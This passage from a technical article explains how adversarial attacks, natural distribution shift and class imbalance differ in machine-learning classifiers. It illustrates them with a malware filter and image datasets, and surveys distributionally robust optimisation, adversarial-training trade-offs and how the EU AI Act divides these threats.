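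In one building, the model helps guard a door that requires a badge and a PIN. Someone in a hat could follow an authorised person through without being counted, which would violate the building's security policy. The other building is a pharmacy, where the model counts the customers waiting in line so that managers can plan staffing. Anyone may enter, and the security policy protects only the count and the customers' identities. Failing to count customers in hats makes the count less accurate, and may make shops in cold regions hard to compare with shops in warm ones, but it doesn't violate the security policy.

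According to SEI, the wearer's intention does not determine whether a hat is a security risk or only a robustness concern. Even a hat designed to fool this particular model would be only a robustness concern in the pharmacy. An ordinary hat is a security risk at the door because an intruder could wear one.

The remedy still depends on intention and response. If hats confuse the model only because the weather has turned cold, training it on pictures of people in hats should fix the problem in both buildings, but someone who designs hats to defeat the model can design another after the retraining. The three tests therefore help a developer choose a remedy, while the security policy determines how much harm an error does and how urgently it needs fixing.

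### Three audits that each report 70%

Suppose the app store's test contains 1,000 malicious apps, 900 from a common family and 100 from a rare one. The filter catches 95% of the common family (855 apps) and 45% of the rare family (45 apps), so its recall is 90%. A year later, an audit reports 70%. This could have happened in at least three ways:

- **Equal weighting:** The auditor averaged the two families' recall, (95% + 45%) / 2, instead of counting all the apps together. Neither the apps nor the filter has changed.
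- **Platform update:** A new version of the phone's operating system changed the code of most apps. The filter now catches 75% of the common family and 25% of the rare one, or 675 + 25 = 700 apps.
- **Evasion:** Malware authors altered 200 of the 900 apps that the filter used to catch, and it now misses all 200.

The table assumes that the authors altered 180 apps from the common family and 20 from the rare one.

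| | Before | Equal weighting | Platform update | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, common family | 95% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall, rare family | 45% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| Recall, all malicious apps | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Figure in the audit | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Results by family reveal the equal weighting, because neither family's recall has changed. They cannot distinguish the platform update from evasion, because those two columns are identical. To distinguish them, the store needs to break the results down by platform version and by each app's history. If the update is the cause, recall will be low on apps built for the new version, including those from authors with no previous rejections. If evasion is the cause, the filter will miss all 200 apps whose earlier versions it rejected, but will still catch 700 of the other 800, or 87.5%.

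If the store mistakes the effect of equal weighting for a natural shift, it may retrain the filter on recent apps. These have the same 90/10 mix, so the rare family will still have few examples. Adversarial training wouldn't fix that shortage either, and could lower accuracy on unaltered apps. The store should collect more examples of the rare family if it cares about catching it or expects it to spread. If the rare family grew to half of all malware, the filter really would catch only 70%.

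If the store mistakes the platform update for class imbalance, it may give the rare family more weight in training. Even if this restores the rare family's recall to 45%, overall recall rises only from 70% to 72%, because 180 of the 200 newly missed apps belong to the common family. Limiting submissions would not help either, and would delay honest developers updating their apps. The store needs correctly labelled apps built for the new version.

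If the store mistakes evasion for a natural shift, it may retrain on the 200 altered apps and see recall recover, but the authors can then alter their apps again. If retraining takes 30 days and the authors adapt in three, their apps will get through for about ten days out of every eleven. Retraining is still useful, but the store also has to slow the authors down, for example by limiting submissions and sending altered versions of rejected apps to a human reviewer.

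### What the diagnostic tools can and cannot reveal

Breaking results down by class and group is the simplest tool, but it requires correct labels and enough cases in each group. With 900 apps from the common family, the margin of error on a recall of 95% is about 1.4 percentage points (at 95% confidence). With 100 apps from the rare family, the margin on a recall of 45% is about ten points. An auditor could detect a fall from 45% to 25%, but not one from 45% to 40%. The breakdown also won't reveal a weak group that nobody has defined.

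Labels often arrive late, and a store may want to know sooner whether the share of malware has changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate the new class shares from a model's outputs on unlabelled data. They start from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each label to cases of each true class. With two classes, it supplies the recall and the false-positive rate. If π is the new share of malware, the filter should flag

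flagged share = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If a store's malware classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it flags 1.89% of the apps, the store would estimate the share of malware as (0.0189 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 1%. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its outputs differ enough between the classes, because the formula would divide by zero if recall equalled the false-positive rate. The estimate also requires every class that occurs in use to occur in the training data.

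*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with one that replaces the true class probabilities with the model's predicted probabilities and looks for the class shares that best explain the new data. Both assume label shift, meaning the inputs within each class look the same as before.

The estimate can be falsely reassuring if that assumption fails. Suppose the filter's recall is 70% after the platform update, while 10% of apps are still malicious and the false-positive rate is still 1%. The filter then flags 7.9% of all apps. The formula, which uses the old recall of 90%, gives a malware share of 7.8%. The store would conclude that malware had declined when its filter was missing more of it. Evasion that lowered recall by the same amount would produce the same flagged share and the same wrong conclusion.

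Once it has new labels, a developer can split a rise in error into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed labels. Let p(x) and q(x) be the old and new shares of each kind of input, and let e(x) and e′(x) be the model's old and new error rates on it. Then

new error − old error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x) + Σ q(x) [e′(x) − e(x)]

The first sum measures how much the new mix of inputs would have lowered performance if the relation between inputs and labels had stayed the same. The second measures the effect of the change in that relation.

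Suppose the filter misclassified 20% of apps containing a certain advertising toolkit and 2% of all others. The toolkit's share of apps then grows from 5% to 25%, and the error rate on apps with the toolkit rises to 30%. Total error goes from 2.9% to 9.0%. Changed inputs account for 3.6 points of the 6.1-point increase, and changed labels account for the other 2.5. If the store retrained the filter on more apps with the toolkit, but with only old labels, it could at best address the 3.6 points.

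The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the developer weights the change in error rates by the old mix instead of the new one, changed inputs account for 5.6 points and changed labels for 0.5. The split also depends on which features the developer uses to sort the inputs, and it can be calculated only if every kind of input occurs in both periods. Most importantly, it doesn't show who caused the change, because malware authors who start using the toolkit to disguise their apps can contribute to both parts.

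Records of repeated queries provide direct evidence for the response test. A store can record which account submitted each app, when, and how closely the app resembles a rejected one. If altered versions of rejected apps pass much more often than similar apps from new developers, someone is probably adapting to the filter. Resubmission alone is weak evidence, because honest developers resubmit too. The filter's original test included 90 false alarms, and many of those developers would have tried again. The store's records also do not show attackers' practice on a substitute model, and attackers who use many accounts may look like unrelated developers.

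A store can also rerun the filter on a fixed set of old, labelled apps. If recall on that set is still 90%, the filter has not changed, so the cause must be the new apps or the way the auditor measured them. But SEI warns that attackers can tamper with the benchmark data used to check a system in operation. They could make a failing model appear sound, or make a sound model appear to degrade so that its owner wastes money on retraining. The second attack looks like natural distribution shift, and a developer can rule it out only by protecting the benchmark data and recording changes to it.

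### How EU law divides the threats

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the threats in different provisions for high-risk systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness or decide university admissions. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and settings the system is for. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate.

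For a credit-scoring system, a recession that changes who repays would come under Article 15(4), and an attack that poisons the training data would come under Article 15(5). Article 10 comes closest to covering structural class imbalance, but it does not require balanced data. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a representative dataset may contain only 1% from that group, which may still be too few cases for the model to learn from. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act's documentation rules also call for accuracy figures for specific groups of people as well as overall. These figures would reveal a group that the model serves badly, but they might not reveal poor performance on a rare class that does not correspond to a group of people, such as an unusual type of fraud.

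Applicants who move money to improve their scores are harder to classify. They are entitled to apply and may not be breaking any rule, so calling them "unauthorised third parties" doesn't seem accurate. Article 15(4) may fit better, because it mentions errors that arise from a system's interaction with people.

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate ones. This differs from SEI's approach, in which the consequences under a security policy matter regardless of intention. If the people counter were a high-risk system, an ordinary winter hat would fall under Article 15(4) and a hat designed to fool the model under Article 15(5), whichever building it was in. Nolte and colleagues call the division artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act defines a cyberthreat to include both kinds of cause. The conflict matters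 in practice because a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

Article 15(4) requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors, but Article 15(5) requires it only to be "resilient" to attacks, with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that this wording makes the robustness duty in Article 15(4) stricter, and suggest that this may be because providers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. A provider that cannot tell whether a platform update or evasion caused a fall in recall would therefore not know which standard applied. Article 15(4) also requires both technical and organisational measures, whereas Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. This omission is odd because limiting access and reviewing suspicious submissions are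 partly organisational.

The Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's "lifecycle" but does not define that word or say what counts as consistent. It also leaves the choice of accuracy metric largely to the provider, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others. In the three audits, for example, equal weighting alone lowered the reported figure from 90% to 70%. The Act's explicit rule on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, applies only to systems that continue to learn after release. Nolte and colleagues point out that a fixed model can also change the data it later receives, as when borrowers adjust to a credit score. They want technical standards and Commission guidelines to settle many of these questions.

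Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. Providers now have until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as credit and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Nolte and colleagues found that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which can include large language models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity, but does not explicitly require them to make the models robust to unintentional problems such as distribution shift. If a provider builds such a model into a high-risk system, the system must still meet the requirements of Article 15.

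## Why protection against one does not imply protection against the others

A remedy for one threat may leave the others untouched. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss on one distribution. Robust training minimises its highest expected loss over a collection of distributions, called the uncertainty set, and its guarantees cover only the distributions in that set. The sets that researchers use for rare classes and for attacks do not contain one another, and natural distribution shift has no agreed set, so a guarantee against one threat does not extend to the others.

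In symbols, robust training looks for

min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q L(y, f_θ(x)) ]

where θ is the model's parameters, U is the uncertainty set, Q is a distribution in it and E_Q is the average over Q. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If a model's highest error over U is 5%, its error is at most 5% under every distribution in U. The guarantee extends to another set V if U contains V. Outside U the model may still do well, but its training gives no assurance of that.

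### Reweighting and moving the data

In worst-group training, the developer sorts the training data into groups, such as the four combinations of bird type and background in Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) defines the uncertainty set U as all mixtures of these groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. Minimising the maximum loss over U therefore means minimising the loss on the worst group. If the groups are classes, U includes every label shift, even one that leaves only the rarest class.

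A divergence set gives each training example its own weight, r = q / p, where p is the example's old share of the data and q is its new share. The weights must average 1, and a divergence limits how far they can be from 1. With the Pearson divergence, for example, the average of (r − 1)² must not exceed a limit δ.

Reweighting a dataset can't create a new input, because an input absent from the data has a share of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. If an app store reweights its 10,000 apps, an app that a malware author rewrites tomorrow will still not be among them. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) points out that protection against attacks requires a set that includes inputs absent from the data.

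A Wasserstein set does include them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average movement of cases needed to turn one into the other, under a chosen measure of movement. If that measure is distance, an attacker limited to an average of 0.1 can move every case by 0.1, or move a tenth of them by 1 and leave the rest alone. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) train models against all distributions within such a limit. If the limit applies to each case instead of to the average, the result is the adversarial training described earlier, as Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*.

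When the attacker can change only the inputs, Sinha and colleagues treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. This also fixes the class shares, because going from 1% malware to 10% would require some harmless cases to become malicious, which would put the new distribution outside a Wasserstein set of any size. The Wasserstein set therefore contains no label shift, while mixtures of the training groups contain no new inputs, so neither set contains the other. A developer could make the distance between labels finite, but the Wasserstein set would then include distributions in which harmless apps are labelled "malicious".

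| Uncertainty set | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of groups | The share of each group | The examples within each group |
| Reweighting within a divergence limit | The weight of each example | The inputs and their labels |
| Movement within a distance limit, labels fixed | The inputs | The class shares |

### Natural shift has no agreed set

Reweighting can represent some covariate shifts, as in the earlier survey example. But the photographs in ImageNetV2 are new, so neither reweighting old photographs nor altering them slightly describes the shift well. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, propose a definition of robustness meant to cover both attacks and shifts, but they found it very difficult to specify a general enough family of changes once the changes are no longer small.

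If someone does specify the change, they can prove a simple bound:

accuracy after the change ≥ α − ε − δ

Here α is the original accuracy, ε is the probability that the change alters the true label, and δ is the probability that it alters the model's answer. A model with 95% accuracy that changes its answer on 3% of cases keeps at least 92% accuracy if no true labels change. If the true label changes in half the cases, that minimum falls to 42%. Tibo and colleagues do not establish how far robustness to one specified change implies robustness to another. For large, unknown shifts, they learn a correction from unlabelled examples collected under the new conditions, so their method adapts to a shift after it has happened.

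### One classifier with three error rates

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 900 cases from class A and 100 from class B. The classifier gets 18 A cases and 30 B cases wrong. An attacker who can alter each input within some limit could cause it to misclassify a further 360 A cases and 20 B cases. The average error is 48 / 1,000, or 4.8%. The worst-class error is 30 / 100, or 30%. The error under attack is (48 + 380) / 1,000, or 42.8%.

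Each of these figures can improve without the others:

| | Wrong, A | Wrong, B | Attackable, A | Attackable, B | Average error | Worst-class error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 18 | 30 | 360 | 20 | 4.8% | 30% | 42.8% |
| Fewer mistakes on A | 8 | 30 | 370 | 20 | 3.8% | 30% | 42.8% |
| Boundary moved in favour of B | 33 | 15 | 345 | 35 | 4.8% | 15% | 42.8% |
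| Wider margins around A | 18 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 4.8% | 30% | 12.8% |

In the second row, the classifier gets ten more A cases right, but they lie so close to the boundary that the attacker can push them back across it. In the third, moving the boundary corrects 15 B cases but makes 15 A cases wrong. All 30 lie close to the boundary, so they count as errors under attack both before and after the move. In the last row, 300 A cases move out of the attacker's reach, but the classifier gives every unaltered case the same label as before.

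The three figures are partly linked. The error under attack includes the ordinary errors, so it can't be lower than the average error. If the error under attack were only 1%, at most ten cases could be wrong, which would cap the error on class B at 10%. But in a class with only ten cases, every case could still be wrong. Strong enough protection against attacks therefore implies some protection for rare classes, but current models are far from that strong. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an error of about 25% under attack, and each class makes up only 10% of the test images, so that error rate could include every image in a class.

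All three figures come from the same 1,000 cases, so none of them bounds the error after a natural shift. If next year's A cases look different, the classifier could do much worse on them.

### When robust training reduces to ordinary training

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that training a classifier for the worst case over a divergence set mostly gives the same classifier as ordinary training. The method is therefore less useful for protecting rare classes than it seems, even though its worst-case weights fall on the cases the model gets wrong.

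If every mistake counts as 1, the harshest reweighting increases the weight of all the wrong cases equally, whichever class they belong to. With the Pearson divergence and a small enough limit δ, an average error e becomes

worst-case error = e + √(δ e (1 − e))

which depends only on e. With δ = 0.5, the original classifier's 4.8% becomes 19.9%. Now take a classifier with 45 errors on A and five on B, which is 5% of each class. Its worst-case error is 20.4%, so a developer who minimised this quantity would prefer the original classifier, which misses 30% of class B. Hu and colleagues show that the ranking always follows the average error in this way, unless the worst case has already reached 100%.

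Training usually minimises a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, but this doesn't solve the problem. With two classes, a solution to the reweighted training problem also solves an ordinary one with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

The adversary in this calculation has too much freedom, because it can weight every case separately. Hu and colleagues restrict it by giving all the cases in a class the same weight. Write p_z for the share of class z and e_z for the error on it. For small enough δ,

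worst-case error = e + √δ × √( Σ p_z (e_z − e)² )

The original classifier now scores 4.8% + 0.707 × 8.4%, or 10.7%, while the evenly spread one stays at 5.0%. The ranking reverses because the formula penalises differences between classes.

The tests covered eight datasets and used linear models. On a letter-recognition dataset, ordinary training gave an error of 14.3%, which rose to 36.6% under the worst permitted change in class shares. Weighting each case separately gave errors of 15.2% without the shift and 34.7% with it, while weighting by class gave 19.3% and 22.5%. The effect of class weighting on ordinary error varied a lot between datasets. On a phishing dataset, it slightly improved both figures, but on satellite images it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and did not reduce the error under the shift.

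### Low training loss is not enough

Robust training can fail even on distributions inside its uncertainty set. Sagawa and colleagues used standard settings to train networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Accuracy on new images from the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary and worst-group training. Both networks fitted almost every training image, so changing the groups' weights had little effect, as with the reweighting described earlier.

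A much stronger penalty on large parameters stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group training then reached 86.7% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. On Waterbirds the figures were 84.6% and 21.3%. Worst-group training worked because the penalty narrowed the gap between training and test performance in the smallest groups, such as the waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, which have only 56 training images.

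Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found a similar gap between loss and errors for Wasserstein sets. They prove that a model with no errors under attack can have a higher worst-case loss than one that is almost always wrong. For example, suppose no permitted change alters two models' outputs, and the loss on each case is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. One model always gives the right label 51%, so it makes no errors and has a loss of 0.67. The other gives it 49.9% on nine cases in ten and 99% on the tenth, so it is wrong 90% of the time but has a loss of only 0.63. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two measures ranked in opposite orders.

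### Sets that combine reweighting and movement

A single set can include changes to both the weights of cases and their features, so the gaps between the sets are avoidable. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) builds such a set by treating a case's weight as an extra coordinate, so that one budget limits both kinds of change. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains that the worst-case adversary then changes weights and features at once.

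Birrell and Shen study a related set, for which training alters the inputs and gives more weight to the altered inputs with the highest loss. They prove that the lowest worst-case loss computed from a sample approaches the true value as the sample grows. This result addresses sampling error, but the developer still has to choose the right set and budget.

Worst-group training assumes that each group looks the same in use as in training, which is doubtful for a group with few examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) relaxes this assumption. The method trains against all mixtures of the groups, and also lets the cases in each group move by up to ε / √n, where n is the group's size. In Waterbirds, cases in the smallest group can move about eight times as far as those in the largest. Distance is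 measured in the network's internal representation instead of in pixels, so that a small movement should correspond to a small change in meaning.

The method was tested on an altered version of CelebA in which the blond men wore glasses only in the test images. Ordinary worst-group training was 59.8% accurate on the worst group, compared with 89.3% on the unaltered dataset. The new method was 72.1% accurate, compared with 90.4%. It recovered part of the loss, but a change as ordinary as adding glasses still lowered its accuracy by 18.3 percentage points.

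The set of shifts considered excludes new groups and changed labels. The main experiments also did not include attacks, and a change that is tiny in pixels may be large in the internal representation. The results are therefore evidence of protection against shifts in group shares and shifts within groups, but not yet against an attacker.

### Could a broad enough set cover everything?

Protection against one threat could in principle cover another, since a guarantee over a large set of distributions covers every smaller set inside it. But a set large enough to do this can make the guarantee too conservative to be useful. For example, a developer may want the set to include the case where a class with a 1% share becomes the whole dataset. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, this requires a limit of log 100, or about 4.6. The same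 limit lets any other 1% of the cases become the whole dataset, including cases that the model gets wrong. Every classifier with an error rate of 1% or more then has a worst-case error of 100%, so this measure can't be used to distinguish a good classifier from a useless one.

If the set of distributions also includes concept shift, such as the reversed labels discussed earlier, no classifier can have a worst-case error below 50%. Sagawa and colleagues built their set from groups partly because broad divergence sets can produce "overly pessimistic models" trained for implausible distributions.

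Large sets are also hard to search. Sinha and colleagues' method is efficient when the loss is smooth and the permitted movements are small to moderate. Even then, training took five to ten times as long as usual. They also prove that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for networks that use ReLU, a common type of unit, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), a well-designed ambiguity set should reach beyond the training data, stay realistic and allow efficient computation. Knowledge of how the data tend to change can help keep the set realistic. In *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026), for example, a shift in demand can combine a daily pattern with a pattern across locations. This restriction excludes many implausible shifts,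 but it can also exclude an attacker's changes, which need not follow the usual patterns.

### Would more data or better models help with all three?

More data can't always remove the conflict between ordinary accuracy and protection against attacks. Mehrabi and colleagues studied simple models with unlimited training data, so that any remaining conflict could not come from a shortage of examples. For linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, they show that

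error under attack = ( √(ordinary error) + ε ‖θ‖ )²

where ε is the attacker's budget and ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights. Suppose y = 2x plus noise, x and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and ε = 0.5. A model that predicts 2x has the lowest possible ordinary error, 1.00, but an error of 4.00 under attack. A model that predicts 1.5x has an ordinary error of 1.25 and an error of 3.49 under attack. Collecting more examples would only confirm that the true slope is 2.

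The conflict does not arise in every problem. Mehrabi and colleagues found that a single linear classifier minimises both errors in one classification problem with Gaussian classes and Euclidean distance. They also cite work arguing that extra unlabelled data can reduce the conflict in practice. Their results show that the conflict can persist with unlimited data, but their models are much simpler than modern networks, so the results do not show how often this happens.

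For rare classes, it matters which data a developer adds, as in the cats-and-dogs experiment of Chatterji and colleagues. Better models often improve on several measures together, as the newer image models did, but high average performance can hide serious weaknesses. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds network was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% on its worst group, and KataGo lost to its adversaries despite being superhuman at Go.

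## What defences against attackers do to shifted data and rare classes

A defence against attackers can reduce a model's accuracy on shifted data or rare classes. Adversarial training can do this because it changes which features the model relies on and which classes it gets right. Filtering suspected poison out of the training data can do it because it changes what the model can learn.

### Why adversarial training can favour spurious features

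Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. In their set-up, a few core features determine the answer. Spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information once those are known, so the best model gives the spurious features no weight when there is no attacker.

An attacker who can change the inputs within a limit ε can move the prediction by up to εN, where N measures the size of the model's weights. The attacker always moves it in the direction that makes the existing error larger. For normally distributed data, the average squared error becomes

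error under attack = s² + 1.6 ε s N + ε² N²

where s² is the ordinary error and 1.6 is 2√(2/π), rounded. (The formula of Mehrabi and colleagues has a 2 in place of the 1.6, because their attacker can spend more of the budget on some cases than on others.) Adversarial training therefore accepts some extra ordinary error in exchange for a smaller N. The definition of N depends on what the attacker's limit applies to:

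- **Total length of the change (the ℓ2 norm):** N is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- **Sum of the changes (ℓ1):** N is the largest weight, ignoring signs.
- **Change to each feature (ℓ∞):** N is the sum of the weights, ignoring signs.

Splitting one weight between two features makes the first two smaller but leaves the third unchanged. Suppose the answer is a core feature with a variance of 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious feature equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. One model gives the core feature a weight of 1, and another gives each feature a weight of 0.5. With ε = 0.5, their average squared errors are:

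| | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Attack with a limit on total length | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Attack with a limit on the sum of changes | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Attack with a limit on each feature | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the spurious feature on a scale three times as large | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| No attack, after the correlation disappears | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Moayeri and colleagues explain the pattern as a game. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on them. If the model also uses spurious features, the attacker has to spread the budget more thinly. Adding spurious features doesn't help when the limit applies to each feature separately, because the attacker can then change more features without changing the others any less. But if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale, a change within the same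 limit disturbs it proportionally less, and relying on it helps again. The last row of the table shows the downside of this reliance, which the developer won't see until the data shift.

In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that a larger budget increased reliance on spurious features under the first two kinds of limit. With a large enough budget and a limit on the sum of changes, the model weighted all features equally. With four core and six spurious features, 60% of the model's squared weight would then be on the spurious ones. Breaking the simulated correlations consistently harmed models that could use every feature more than models restricted to the core features.

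The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, such as a bird and its background, so it does not cover entangled features, such as an object and its colour. It also describes the ideal result of adversarial training with unlimited data.

### Twenty adversarially trained ResNets

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty image classifiers that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The classifiers used two architectures, ResNet18 and ResNet50, each trained with five limits on the total length of the change to an image and five on the change to each pixel value. The researchers compared them with standard versions of both.

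One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random image. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model depends on backgrounds. The standard ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the ResNet50 trained with the largest total-length limit lost 18.9%.

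The team also trained a new final layer for each network on Waterbirds, leaving the rest of the network fixed so that it stayed robust. They compared accuracy on birds in usual and unusual surroundings. The table shows how many adversarially trained models had a larger accuracy gap between the two than the standard model with the same architecture.

| Test | Limit on total length | Limit on each pixel value |
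|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence is strong for total-length limits, but for limits on each pixel value, five or six out of ten is about what we would expect if the training made no consistent difference. These counts may understate the problem because adversarially trained models have less accuracy to lose. The ResNet50 that lost 18.9% was 56.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 75.8% for the standard ResNet50.

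Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the background and compared the loss of accuracy. Training with a limit on the total length of the attacker's change made models relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets. Training with a limit on the change to each pixel value did so on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet, which has a thousand. They suggest that this reflects the role of scale in their theory. Ten very different classes tend to have very different backgrounds, so an attacker needs a large change to make one background resemble another, whereas with a thousand classes some backgrounds are already nearly alike.

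To test natural distribution shift more directly, the team compared ObjectNet with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. ObjectNet breaks the usual link between objects and their surroundings, whereas ImageNet-C corrupts both together and leaves the link intact. On ImageNet-C, every model kept roughly the same proportion of its ordinary accuracy, but on ObjectNet the adversarially trained models kept a smaller proportion than the standard ones. The theory predicts this result if adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds.

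The ObjectNet evidence is not conclusive, because the dataset also changes the angle and rotation of objects, which affects how the objects themselves look. Comparing the proportion of accuracy that models keep may also fail to correct for lower ordinary accuracy, since weak ordinary models may keep a smaller proportion too. Taori and colleagues' comparison with ordinary models of equal accuracy is a stricter test. The swapped backgrounds of ImageNet-9 are therefore better evidence for the mechanism, even though the images are artificial.

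Moayeri and colleagues found a case in which relying on a spurious feature made models more robust to attacks, although researchers had previously argued that such reliance makes models vulnerable. They tinted the images in CIFAR-10 so that five classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener, and trained ordinary ResNet18s on them. A stronger link between tint and class made the models more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. This gain was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. A developer who measures accuracy under attack only on data like the training data could therefore choose a model that scores well because it relies on a spurious feature.

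### When perturbations help under shift

The results for limits on each pixel value are weaker, so a more favourable view is possible. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions in which perturbations limited in this way make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. They analysed a two-class problem with one core and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training and how well each feature separates the classes.

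Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the model and the attack keep changing together, so the analysis replaces it with two stages. First, a classifier learns from clean data. Then a second classifier learns from the same examples after each has been moved in the direction that most misleads the first classifier. The test data are unaltered, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in only half of them.

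A simplified calculation shows how the second classifier can do better. Suppose the core feature averages 2 in the direction of the correct label. The spurious feature has the same average size, but it points towards the correct label in 75% of cases and away from it in 25%, so its average in the direction of the label is 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1. Moving every feature by 0.5 against the label reduces the core feature's average to 1.5, a loss of 25%, and the spurious feature's to 0.5, a loss of 50%. This favours putting relatively more weight on the core feature in the second classifier.

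The result reverses if the spurious feature is strong enough. If the feature averages 3 and agrees with the label in 95% of cases, its average in the direction of the label is 2.7. The same perturbation reduces that average by only 19%, so the second classifier relies on the feature more than the first did.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. When the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the class, training on perturbations with a limit on each feature improved accuracy under shift across a wide range of conditions. When the correlation was severe, this training helped only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one did. Training on perturbations with a limit on total length did not consistently improve accuracy.

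The experiments used only synthetic data, with two features and linear classifiers. Standard adversarial training on the same data gave similar results to the two-stage version, which supports the simplification. The main analysis used very small perturbations of 0.01, while the class averages were between 0.5 and 3 from the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how well a feature separates the classes in real data, so a developer can't easily tell which case applies. Moayeri and colleagues found that a few of the larger networks they tested relied less on backgrounds after training with a limit on how much each pixel could change. The earlier theory could not explain this. Wang and colleagues' result might, but nobody has yet tested that explanation on those networks.

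If the data has a known shortcut, a developer could measure the performance gap between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that break it, both before and after adversarial training. The type of limit placed on the adversarial perturbations matters as well as its size.

### Unequal protection when the classes are equal in size

Adversarial training can also distribute errors unevenly between classes, even if every class has the same number of examples. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equal in size. With ordinary training, error rates on unaltered images were about 7%, give or take five points between classes. After adversarial training, the differences were much larger:

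| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars (best class) | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Average of all classes | 84.5% | 43.6% |
| Cats | 67.2% | 17.6% |

The ordinary model got every image wrong under attack, so its robust accuracy was the same for every class. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy for both cats and cars, but cars gained nearly four times as much. Clean accuracy also fell more for cats. A user who mostly submits pictures of cats and is never attacked would be worse off with the robust model.

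Benz and colleagues reported similar disparities across datasets, architectures and training settings in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020). They attribute part of the problem to classes that share features. Cats and dogs look more like each other than like cars, so a classifier has less room for a safety margin around cats, and extra training examples would not reduce that resemblance.

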